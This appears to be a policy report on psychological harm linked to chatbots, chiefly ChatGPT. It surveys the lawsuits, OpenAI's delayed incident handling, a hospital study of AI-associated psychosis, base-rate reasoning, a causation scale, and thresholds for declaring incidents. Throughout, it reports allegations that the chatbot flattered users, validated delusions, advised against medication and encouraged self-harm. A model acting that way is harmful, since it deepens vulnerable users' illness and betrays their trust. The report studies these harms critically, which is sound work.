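These intervals are not strictly comparable. The first signal is only the earliest one known publicly, and the company may have learned of a death some time after it happened. OpenAI could also undo the April update by restoring a model it already had, whereas teaching a new model to challenge delusions takes months. A screenshot was enough to prove the flattery, but staff would have had to read a long chat history, and perhaps speak to the family, to recognise a delusion.

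So some of the delay in fixing the harm was to be expected, but declaring an incident takes no longer for a difficult problem than for an easy one. In March, OpenAI could have given someone a deadline to reply to the people who had written in, ask for their transcripts and search for similar conversations. Altman's request to look into the emails may have led to some of this, but the company still wasn't searching conversations for psychological distress that spring.

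### The lawsuits by December 2026

In November 2025, seven more suits followed the Raine case, and Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) raised the possibility of a mass tort, a large group of injury claims over the same product. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits (12 by another count) despite objections from one plaintiffs' lawyer, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. Each case remains separate, but one judge handles the evidence and legal questions they share. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers Allan Brooks's suit.

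By July, there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. By December, there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That month, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

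Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product, because the families could then use product liability law, which has stricter standards. They argue that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. In May 2025, the federal judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed and treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). That early ruling came from a different court, so it does not settle the question in California.

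A federal suit is also proceeding over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates blame ChatGPT for intensifying his paranoid delusions. OpenAI and the other defendants asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the suit over Adams's death is part of the coordinated state proceeding. He refused in April 2026, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. Courthouse News quotes his "substantial doubt" about whether the state case would resolve the federal one. Evidence about the same conversations could therefore emerge in both courts.

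State governments have also taken legal action. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in spring 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), and sued the company in June. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful, including by encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. The suits also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A mother in Hawaii makes the same accusation in a proposed class action, described in Maxwell's *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data*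 (2026).

A claim about misleading statements may suit gradual harm better than a wrongful-death claim. In a wrongful-death case, the family has to connect one person's decline to the chatbot. A state suing over misleading statements can instead compare what the company knew about its users as a whole with what it told the public.

People can also complain to the FTC for free and without a lawyer. WIRED reported in October 2025 that the agency had received about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT since its launch. Most concerned ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but at least seven described delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. A mother in Salt Lake City complained on 13 March 2025, the same month the emails reached Altman, that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication. But the FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints,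 and a few serious ones are easy to overlook among 200.

### Why outside triggers work

A family can often see more of a case than the company does. After a death, parents may have access to the whole account and a strong reason to read all of it, including conversations that automated checks passed. They can also compare the messages with what they remember of their child's sleep, moods and friendships. At the time, OpenAI had the same transcripts but no process for finding the ones that mattered.

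A lawsuit also forces a company to do some of what it would do after declaring an incident. Someone has to take charge of the response, and the court sets the deadlines. OpenAI could reasonably have ignored one worrying email among thousands, but it had to answer the Raine complaint, and did so 91 days after the suit began.

Courts can also make private records public. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs can ask when staff first raised concerns and who overruled them. OpenAI submitted Adam Raine's transcripts under seal and said the complaint quoted them selectively. According to a December 2025 update to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the family then chose to keep only a small portion sealed. If the court agrees, outsiders could use the rest to check both sides' accounts.

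Publicity puts pressure on a company even before a court has ruled. The Rolling Stone article and the June investigation had no legal force, but they made the harm visible to users, investors and legislators. They could also help other families recognise what was happening to a relative. An internal alert can't do this, because people outside the company don't see it and so can't connect it to a second case.

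### What outside triggers miss

Lawsuits over-represent deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the motion for coordination, which discusses eight early suits, five of them over deaths. In contrast, only four of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed described a death by suicide, and The New York Times counted three deaths among nearly 50 crises. Neither collection is a representative sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a company would have a very distorted picture of harm if it learned about it only from lawsuits.

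Some survivors do sue, including Brooks. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes another plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder and alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, filed suits that October for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Both allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, and both are now recovering. But survivors won't sue while they still believe the chatbot. They have to recognise what happened, preserve the record and be willing to make their delusions public, even though those who have recovered may want to forget the experience.

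Dependence that never leads to a crisis is even less likely to reach a court. A person who has gradually stopped seeing friends may have no hospital bill, no date of injury and no single reply to complain about. Firms that charge clients only if they win, such as Edelson PC, also have good reason to prefer cases of severe harm with a clear record. Thousands of people with milder harm may therefore not find a lawyer, even if their combined harm is greater.

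Families also matter, because if someone dies without close relatives, perhaps nobody will open the account. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a suit by the mother of a woman who died. Distance is a further obstacle, and some families outside the United States may never file a suit. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son Mathias into dark philosophical conversations before the boy's suicide in April 2026. Lebanese police examined the boy's devices, but the family said they heard nothing for three months. Habib eventually found American lawyers and became the first plaintiff from the Middle East in the coordinated cases.

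Settlements can bring families money without the stress of a trial, which is a good reason to accept one, but they also end the process that might have made internal records public. The terms of Character.AI's settlement are undisclosed, so outsiders, including companies with similar products, cannot tell what Character.AI agreed to pay or whether it promised any changes.

The number of suits is also a poor guide to which chatbot is most dangerous. PolitiFact reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT drew about 71% of traffic to generative AI services, so OpenAI would likely face most of the claims even if its product were no worse than others. Edelson PC filed the first wrongful-death suit over Google's Gemini in March 2026. The timing of that suit does not show that Gemini was safe before then or that it had just become unsafe.

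The main problem with outside triggers is that they come late. In two of the five cases in the table, the company made its first public change within hours of the trigger, but in both, someone had died months earlier.

### Whether fear of liability discourages declaring

Companies may have delayed declaring incidents because plaintiffs could use the declarations against them. Some evidence supports this explanation, since lawyers do build cases on companies' own safety records. The Raines rely on what OpenAI's systems allegedly detected in their son's conversations. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims rely on an alleged recommendation by OpenAI's reviewers to alert the police. In another suit, a woman alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged her stalker's account before a reviewer restored it. The October state suits cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident with its autonomous agents.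 A company that had never looked for harm would have fewer such records, which gives companies a reason not to look.

OpenAI's conduct, however, does not fit this explanation well. In May 2025, while Garcia's suit against a competitor was pending, it published a review that connected its own update to mental health risks. In August it admitted that GPT-4o had missed delusions. On the day the Raines sued, it said that its safeguards could fail in long conversations. Two months later, with the case pending, it published figures implying that over a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Edelson PC says that Altman publicly apologised over Tumbler Ridge in the week before the first families sued. A company concerned mainly with liability would probably have said much less, although OpenAI made most of these statements only after publicity and worded them carefully.

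The delay may also have simpler explanations. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and described mostly commercial and organisational obstacles. Investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence, the product team valued daily use, and colleagues doubted the study that had suggested breaks. Concern for reputation may also have contributed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that 30 people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting have sued, alleging that executives put the company's public image first. No court has tested that claim, and it is hard to separate fear of embarrassment from fear of lawsuits.

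Liability can also encourage a company to act. Knowing about a danger and doing nothing is very damaging, and this is what the Tumbler Ridge families allege. If a company declares an incident, investigates and fixes the problem, its lawyers can at least show that it took the danger seriously. But if it declares one secretly while telling parents the product is safe, the record of that incident could help a state attorney general prove deception.

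On this evidence, fear of liability probably affects what companies write down and publish more than whether they act. This is hard to test because a company can declare an incident without telling anyone outside, as OpenAI may have done over the March emails.

### Work already under way before the suits

The companies object, with some justification, that a change announced after a lawsuit is not necessarily a response to it. OpenAI says its safety work is independent of any litigation, and much of that work did begin before the Raines sued. The MIT study started in 2024. By 4 August 2025, OpenAI had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on ways to grade long conversations and was assembling a mental health advisory group. GPT-5 also came out before the suit, and OpenAI reported that the model gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

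A large model takes months to train and test, so the suit cannot have caused these improvements. Character.AI also cannot have designed its first safety measures in the few hours after Garcia filed. But a company may hear of a case before it is filed, from a reporter asking for comment or a lawyer's letter. Work that began before a suit could also be a response to earlier press reports.

OpenAI did acknowledge some outside influence. Its post of 26 August said that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had made it important to share more now. This is good evidence that outside events affected when OpenAI spoke, but much weaker evidence about when it began the work. The post did not mention the Raine suit specifically.

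The break reminders are a stronger example because the company had the idea months before it acted. The researchers had suggested them by March 2025, but the company did not introduce them until August, after reports of severe effects on users. But this sequence comes from employees' recollections, and other changes at the company over those months may have helped get the proposal adopted. For Character.AI, the best evidence is its own explanation for ending open-ended chat with minors, though a company may find it convenient to present a legal precaution as a response to public concern.

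The Raine suit's effect on parental controls is harder to judge. OpenAI announced the controls on the day of the suit and released them within about five weeks, which suggests that staff had already done much of the work. The suit may have caused the announcement, brought forward the release or made no difference. Plaintiffs can use discovery to request records that could settle this, such as those showing when someone first proposed the controls and when someone approved them.

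## Judging whether the chatbot contributed

Internal records may show when a company knew about a user's decline, but they can't establish whether the chatbot contributed to it. The chatbot may have started the harm, made existing harm worse, or appeared in it without contributing, as when someone who has never used a chatbot becomes convinced that one is spying on them.

### Starting, worsening or only appearing

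Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and two others have proposed finer categories for the chatbot's role. A chatbot is a catalyst if it brings on symptoms in a previously healthy person. It is an amplifier if it worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, and a co-author if it develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. It is an object if the delusion is about the AI itself.

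It is hard to tell whether a chatbot started a user's psychosis or worsened it. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, psychosis often begins when a triggering event, such as a strong drug or a breakup, affects someone with an underlying vulnerability. If a chatbot is the trigger, it is hard to know how long the person would have stayed well without it.

Published cases show how hard it is to judge whether a chatbot contributed. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. The patient in Caldwell and Ho's *Machine madness* (2025) had substance-induced psychosis, an obvious competing explanation.

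A psychiatrist may need to know whether the delusions or the chatbot use came first, but this matters less to a company deciding whether to declare an incident, because a chatbot that makes delusions worse is a problem even if it never causes them.

### The Vanderbilt study

Until recently, the evidence on AI-associated psychosis consisted mostly of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations. In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They began the study after clinicians there noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

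The records covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers searched the notes for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes, discarded incidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups. They agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third researcher settled their disagreements.

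| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode | Median age | Earlier psychiatric hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) | 27.5 | 16 (57%) |
| Delusions involving AI, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) | 36.5 | 22 (79%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) | 29 | 14 (82%) |

The first group made up 0.013% of all the patients. The researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of these cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three, and one case fitted no category. They never classed it as a co-author, perhaps because doctors' notes seldom record how a conversation developed.

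A first episode of psychosis is not always a first illness, which may explain why 17 patients were in a first episode but the chatbot was a catalyst for only three. At least five of the 17 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication. Many probably had early symptoms that the chatbot then made worse. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

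The raters agreed on these categories 83.3% of the time, which implies they disagreed about five or so of the 28 patients. With that much disagreement, different raters might have found six catalysts or none.

A bigger problem is chatbot use that nobody recorded. The study counted a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. The group of neutral users suggests that many cases are missing, because far more than 17 patients with psychosis must have asked a chatbot for something harmless in those three years, and doctors have little reason to record that. The 0.013% is therefore probably too low, and the study can't show what share of chatbot users with psychosis got worse.

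Missing records can also distort the comparisons between groups. Clinicians usually take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for years, so they may learn about chatbot use more often in first episodes. They may have started asking about it after reading the news. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that covers only about 57% of the study. The model's known sycophancy could explain this, but so could growing chatbot use and doctors asking about it more often. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish cause.

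Some errors may instead overstate the chatbot's role. The researchers had no chat logs, and a clinician who has read about "AI psychosis" could blame a chatbot that the patient turned to only after falling ill.

Bergson and colleagues consider their figure broadly consistent with OpenAI's 0.07%. The comparison is weak because their figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in a week.

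Torous had expected a wave of such patients in Boston, but the Harvard Gazette reports that it never came. The two hospitals' experiences differ less than they seem to, because 28 cases in 40 months is less than one a month across a large medical centre. Most psychiatrists there could have gone the whole period without seeing a case.

### How many deaths to expect anyway

People also become psychotic or die by suicide when no chatbot contributed. The background rate is how often this would happen among the same people if the chatbot did not exist. For a product as popular as ChatGPT, even a low background rate means many deaths among its users.

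Among the 800 million weekly users of October 2025, roughly 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year would mean some 72,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect at all. The number of users has since grown to 1.2 billion, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The latest global rate is 8.9 per 100,000, for 2021, as the International Association for Suicide Prevention reported in *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). The updated calculation is:

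1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 107,000 deaths a year, or about 2,050 a week

This estimate is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. The real number could be much higher or lower, but it would still be in the tens of thousands. Most of these people would have used ChatGPT within days of their deaths, simply because they used it every week.

A death after chatbot use is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. A death after a conversation about suicide is only somewhat stronger evidence, because suicidal people are more likely both to raise the subject and to die. If OpenAI's 2025 rate of 0.15% still held, about 1.8 million users a week would now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

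Psychosis presents the same difficulty. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that it often begins in late adolescence or early adulthood, when people use generative AI most. Michigan Medicine cites survey data from RAND, a research institute, in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. About one in five new psychosis patients of that age might therefore have done so even if chatbots played no part in their illness.

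The background rate does not show that chatbots are safe, either. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by just 2%, more than 2,000 additional people would die each year, far more than the 33 coordinated lawsuits could reveal. The estimate of 107,000 suicides a year is far too imprecise to show such an increase, or a decrease of the same size.

### Better evidence of cause

Evidence is stronger when it would be surprising if the chatbot had played no part. In an individual case, the best source of such evidence is the transcripts. They can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, whether the replies supported it, and whether the user then acted on something the chatbot had said. An investigator needs the whole record, because it may be possible to pick either reassuring or damning excerpts from the same months of conversation.

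Timing can more easily show that a chatbot did not start a delusion than that it did. If the delusion was already fixed before the first conversation, the chatbot did not start it, though it may have made it worse. If the delusion came later, heavy chatbot use may still have been an early symptom of the illness rather than a cause. The amount of use is ambiguous too, because illness can keep someone awake and using the chatbot.

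Improvement after someone stops using the chatbot is more informative, but relatives often take the laptop away in the same week that doctors start treatment, so it is impossible to tell which helped. A relapse after the person resumes use can add evidence. MedPage Today (2025) reports that the woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated returned to hospital months later, after she again developed delusions while using ChatGPT. But psychosis can also return for other reasons, such as lost sleep or stopping medication. She was using a newer version of ChatGPT by then, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

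A comparison group measures the background rate directly. Suppose a company releases a new model to a random 50 million users and leaves another 50 million on the old one. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 35,000 people on the old model would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If the new model raised this by 5%, about 1,750 more people in its group would show such signs, while chance would typically produce a difference of only a few hundred. The company could be confident that the new model was responsible, provided it measured both groups the same way.

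The same experiment wouldn't work for suicide. Each group would have about 86 deaths a week, so a 5% rise would mean about four more, which could easily happen by chance. The company also wouldn't know about most of the deaths.

### Grading the link as medicine does

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug. One common tool is the Naranjo scale, which dates from 1981. The answers to its ten questions add up to a score that rates the link between the drug and the illness as doubtful (0 or less), possible (1 to 4), probable (5 to 8) or definite (9 or more).

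In an invented case, a 34-year-old accountant begins using a chatbot in January to research her family tree. She has no history of psychosis and smokes cannabis at weekends. By March she uses the chatbot for four hours a night, sleeps badly and believes she is the secret heir to a throne. The chatbot has repeatedly called her evidence compelling. In April her brother takes her laptop away, and that week doctors admit her to hospital and start antipsychotic medication. The belief fades. In August, still taking the medication, she goes back to the chatbot, and the belief returns within three weeks.

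| Question, in short | Points available | Her score | Does it carry over to chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 if yes | 0 | Yes, but the existing reports are not conclusive |
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | +2 if yes, −1 if no | +2 | Yes, though early psychosis is easy to miss |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 if yes | +1 | Partly, as treatment often starts at the same time |
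| Did it return after restarting? | +2 if yes, −1 if no | +2 | Yes, but deliberately testing this would be unethical |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 if yes, +2 if no | −1 | Yes (here, cannabis and lost sleep) |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 if yes, +1 if no | 0 | No accepted equivalent |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 if yes | 0 | No |
| Did severity follow the dose? | +1 if yes | +1 | Partly, as illness can also increase use |
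| Did a similar drug cause it before? | +1 if yes | 0 | Yes, for other chatbots |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 if yes | +1 | Yes, through a psychiatrist's examination |

Her total is 6, which makes the link probable. A stricter assessor might give no points for improvement, because the medication may explain it, or for dose, because her illness may have caused the long nights. The total would then be 4, which makes the link possible. Without the relapse in August, even the more generous assessor would reach only 4.

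The World Health Organization's system relies on judgement instead of points. Its main categories are certain, probable, possible and unlikely, with two more for cases that lack information. A case is "probable" only if other causes are unlikely, so the accountant's cannabis use might keep her case at "possible".

Both systems work badly for suicide. Nobody can observe whether a person who has died would have improved if they had stopped using the chatbot. Other causes are also nearly always plausible. When they are, and no conclusive earlier reports exist, a suicide can score at most 4 on the Naranjo scale, which makes the link no more than "possible". This limit would apply even if the chatbot had encouraged the person to die in every message.

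This happens because the scale was designed for drugs and has no question about the content of a conversation. A version for chatbots could replace the question about blood levels with one about the transcript, such as whether the replies endorsed the user's belief or discouraged the user from seeking help. It should also record the model version, because a chatbot can change substantially while keeping its name. Researchers would have to test such a scale before anyone relied on its grades.

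### The arguments in court

The families suing OpenAI mostly argue that ChatGPT's design caused the harm and that the company should have foreseen it. Adam Raine's parents call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in their complaint, quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). They also allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his most harmful thoughts, Courthouse News reported. An argument about design suits cumulative harm because the family doesn't have to find one faulty message among months of them.

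The plaintiffs make different claims about the chatbot's role. The San Francisco Focal reports that Charbel Habib alleges in his suit that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas to his son unprompted. This is close to claiming that the chatbot started the harm. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that it deepened delusions he already had, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

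OpenAI argues in the Raine case that Adam was already at risk, because he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the chats shows his death was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also says Adam told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. These claims point to other causes, and to other people who might have intervened.

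The company also argues misuse. Its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and OpenAI says Adam broke them, as PolitiFact reported.

Prior risk is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT started Adam's suicidal thoughts, but a weaker one to the claim that it made them worse. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only one. The more than 100 referrals show that the safeguards often worked, but also that the conversations continued while the system was responding to signs of danger. The misuse argument seems the weakest morally, since terms of use are unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager. It may still matter legally if a court decides that OpenAI could not have foreseen how he would use the product.

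OpenAI has made a related argument in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. When a user has told the chatbot about self-harm, it should be easier to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

The main rulings so far have decided which claims can proceed and in which court, but they haven't settled causation. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Government noted, but the case settled before a trial could test what caused her son's death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, predicts that causation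 will be the central issue in the negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that they will depend heavily on the facts of each case. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment until those facts emerge in court. That is fair when assigning blame, but a company can't wait for a verdict to decide whether to investigate its own product.

### How much proof a declaration needs

Some people hold that a credible link to the chatbot should be enough to declare an incident, because a declaration only opens an inquiry. Much of the evidence that could settle the question, such as full transcripts and comparisons between models, is inside the company, and nobody may look for it until someone is assigned to, so requiring proof first would prevent the company from finding it. Security teams already declare incidents before they are certain, and the EU's code of practice requires only a reasonable suspicion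 that a model was involved. Drug regulators ask doctors to report suspected reactions without proving them, then look for patterns among the reports.

Others worry that premature declarations mislead the public. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) concerns seven lawsuits that no court had decided, but its automated explanation describes ChatGPT's use as "directly linked" to multiple suicides. Readers could easily mistake that for a finding.

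Declarations may also stigmatise users. If people see long conversations with a chatbot as a sign of madness, patients may hide them from their doctors, and hospital records would be even less complete than Vanderbilt's. A nervous company might exclude anyone with a history of psychosis, including people who find the service useful.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. An internal declaration is easier to reverse than a law, which favours the lower standard. Most of the objections also concern publicity, but a company can open an inquiry without announcing that its product has hurt anyone.

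This answers the objections only partly, because an inquiry may require staff to read private conversations, and its records could surface in a lawsuit. A credible link should therefore require evidence that coincidence does not easily explain, such as replies that repeatedly endorsed a delusion. Chatbot use followed by harm is not enough, since roughly 107,000 suicides a year would meet that standard by coincidence. The accountant's case would qualify in April, once her brother sent in the transcripts, even though the link was then only "possible". The company should need much stronger evidence to say publicly that the chatbot caused her illness.

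A company can also be sure that its product does harm but unsure whether it harmed any particular user. In the comparison of two models, 36,750 people using the new one would show signs of psychosis or mania, compared with an expected 35,000 on the old one. The company would have very good evidence that the new model was doing harm, but the chance that it accounted for any particular user's signs would be only about 5%, far below the "more likely than not" standard of a civil court.

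## What threshold should trigger a declaration

A credible link between a chatbot and one person's harm is a good reason to open an inquiry. But a large company receives many worrying messages, and its staff need to know in advance which cases, counts or test results require them to declare an incident. Without a written threshold, the decision depends on who reads the message and how busy they are.

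*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out thresholds for when an AI incident needs several governments to respond together. These are higher than the threshold for a company to investigate its own product, but most of the criteria would be useful for both decisions.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries. They narrowed these to eight, looking for criteria that are relevant to the decision, have a precedent elsewhere and can realistically be judged with the information available at the time. An assessor works through the eight in order.

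| Step | Question | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If not, discard the case |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | The framework excludes no field of use |
| 3 | Did it involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of control? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with others? | If so, assess them as one group |
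| 5 | Has harm in any one category reached Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Does stopping its spread across borders require coordination? | If so, escalate |
| 7 | Does permanent harm have consequences in other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Did a near miss or hazard reveal a poorly controlled risk? | If so, send an alert; if not, discard |

The first step requires little proof. The assessor records high, medium or low confidence that AI contributed, and keeps a low-confidence case open while someone gathers more evidence. A case like the accountant's, with a "possible" link, would therefore move to the next step.

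Under the framework, assessors who can't yet tell whether harm is reversible assume the worst outcome consistent with the first reports and revise that assumption later. Gomez and colleagues take this reasoning from environmental economics, where waiting for better information is valuable only if nobody does anything irreversible in the meantime. Because restoring an older model cannot undo a death, a chatbot company's ability to do so within a day is a poor reason to rate an incident as minor.

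The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. The assessors escalated five: a cyber-espionage campaign, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, two Russian influence operations and psychological harm from chatbots. Two more produced alerts, and the assessors discarded the other three. They discarded OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge user because ChatGPT might have helped to detect the danger but did not cause it. That is reasonable for a framework about AI-caused harm, but a company should probably declare an incident when its own staff miss or overrule a serious warning, even if its chatbot did not cause the danger.

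Gomez and colleagues compared the criteria with existing rules and found several reasons why those rules miss cases. Some require confirmed harm, but the developer who first sees a danger often cannot see what happens to the people affected. Others assess each incident alone and never count small harms together. Some use legal wording that nobody can apply quickly, such as "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The team's shorter paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds that the rules are written for distinct events.

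### Grouping small harms

Step 4 matters most for cumulative harm. In this step, assessors group incidents that are too minor to escalate alone if they share a root cause and happened within a set period. The cause can be technical, such as the same model or dataset; a capability, such as several companies' models all becoming more persuasive; or contextual, such as a common way of deploying chatbots or the same attacker.

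A company can find many technical groups in its own records, but it would need a competitor's data to see that the competitor's chatbot is confirming the same kind of delusion. Gomez and colleagues argue that this requires shared definitions and data-sharing agreements.

A rule for grouping cases into one incident can easily be too broad. If it required only that users had the same model, it could group every unhappy ChatGPT user in a given month. A more useful rule would require the same model version and the same behaviour. For example, it could group five users whose delusions of persecution the same version endorsed within a month.

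European banks already follow a rule of this kind. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, minor incidents count together as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such recurrences every month. At a chatbot company, someone would read the closed cases together each month.

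### Severity and vulnerable users

Grouping causes a problem at step 5. Gomez and colleagues record the psychological-harm case as escalating there on severity, but the step requires Level 4 harm in a single category, and no category reached that level in their assessment.

They may have added up different kinds of harm, so that distress, lost jobs and hospital stays together counted as severe. That would differ from the rule they wrote, and somebody would have to decide how much distress equals a hospital stay. Or they may have thought the harm severe because it affected so many people. The framework treats the number of people as part of severity, but then at least one category should have reached Level 4 for the group as a whole. Reported deaths could also have raised the level for physical harm, though it is uncertain whether the chatbots caused those deaths.

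The severity scale may be partly to blame, since Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that existing scales lack adequate categories for psychological harm. In describing the case, they also give a combined figure of about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, which is too low because OpenAI's 0.07% leaves out suicidal users. The decision to escalate seems right, but the written rule does not clearly lead to it, and another team might use the same rule to discard the case. A company that adopts grouping should therefore specify whether staff add up harm across people, across categories or both.

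Gomez and colleagues also want severity ratings to depend on who is affected. A chatbot that reinforces delusional thinking poses a different risk to someone with existing psychosis than to someone without it. Companies already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use these classifications when rating severity. Gomez and colleagues propose a vulnerability modifier, such as a rule that raises a case by one level if the user is a child.

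Adjusting an incident's rating for the user's vulnerability is sensible for children, because the company may know their age and the law already treats them differently. It is harder for mental illness, because the company seldom knows a user's diagnosis. If a user became ill during the conversations, staff might also count the illness twice, as both a harm and a vulnerability. The modifier should only raise ratings. Otherwise staff could downgrade a case like Allan Brooks's because he had no history of mental illness.

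### Standing conditions and tolerances

Even a good rule for grouping incidents can't be applied until there are incidents to group. A standing condition, such as hundreds of thousands of people showing signs of psychosis or mania every week, has no obvious first case.

DORA's thresholds would be hard to apply to chatbots. One of its tests for a major incident is whether it affects more than 10% of the clients who use a service, or more than 100,000 clients. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is far below 10%, so a company that used the percentage would never declare an incident. It is also more than 100,000 people every week, so a company that used the absolute number could never close one.

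The proposed solution is to declare an incident when the condition changes abnormally. The change may be in rate, severity, or distribution. The rate changes if the share of users with signs of psychosis rises from 0.07% to 0.09%. Severity changes if the number of users stays level but more of them are hospitalized, and distribution changes if the total is flat but the share among teenagers doubles. Gomez and colleagues suggest that reportable events could include a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or crossing a threshold for a particular kind of harm.

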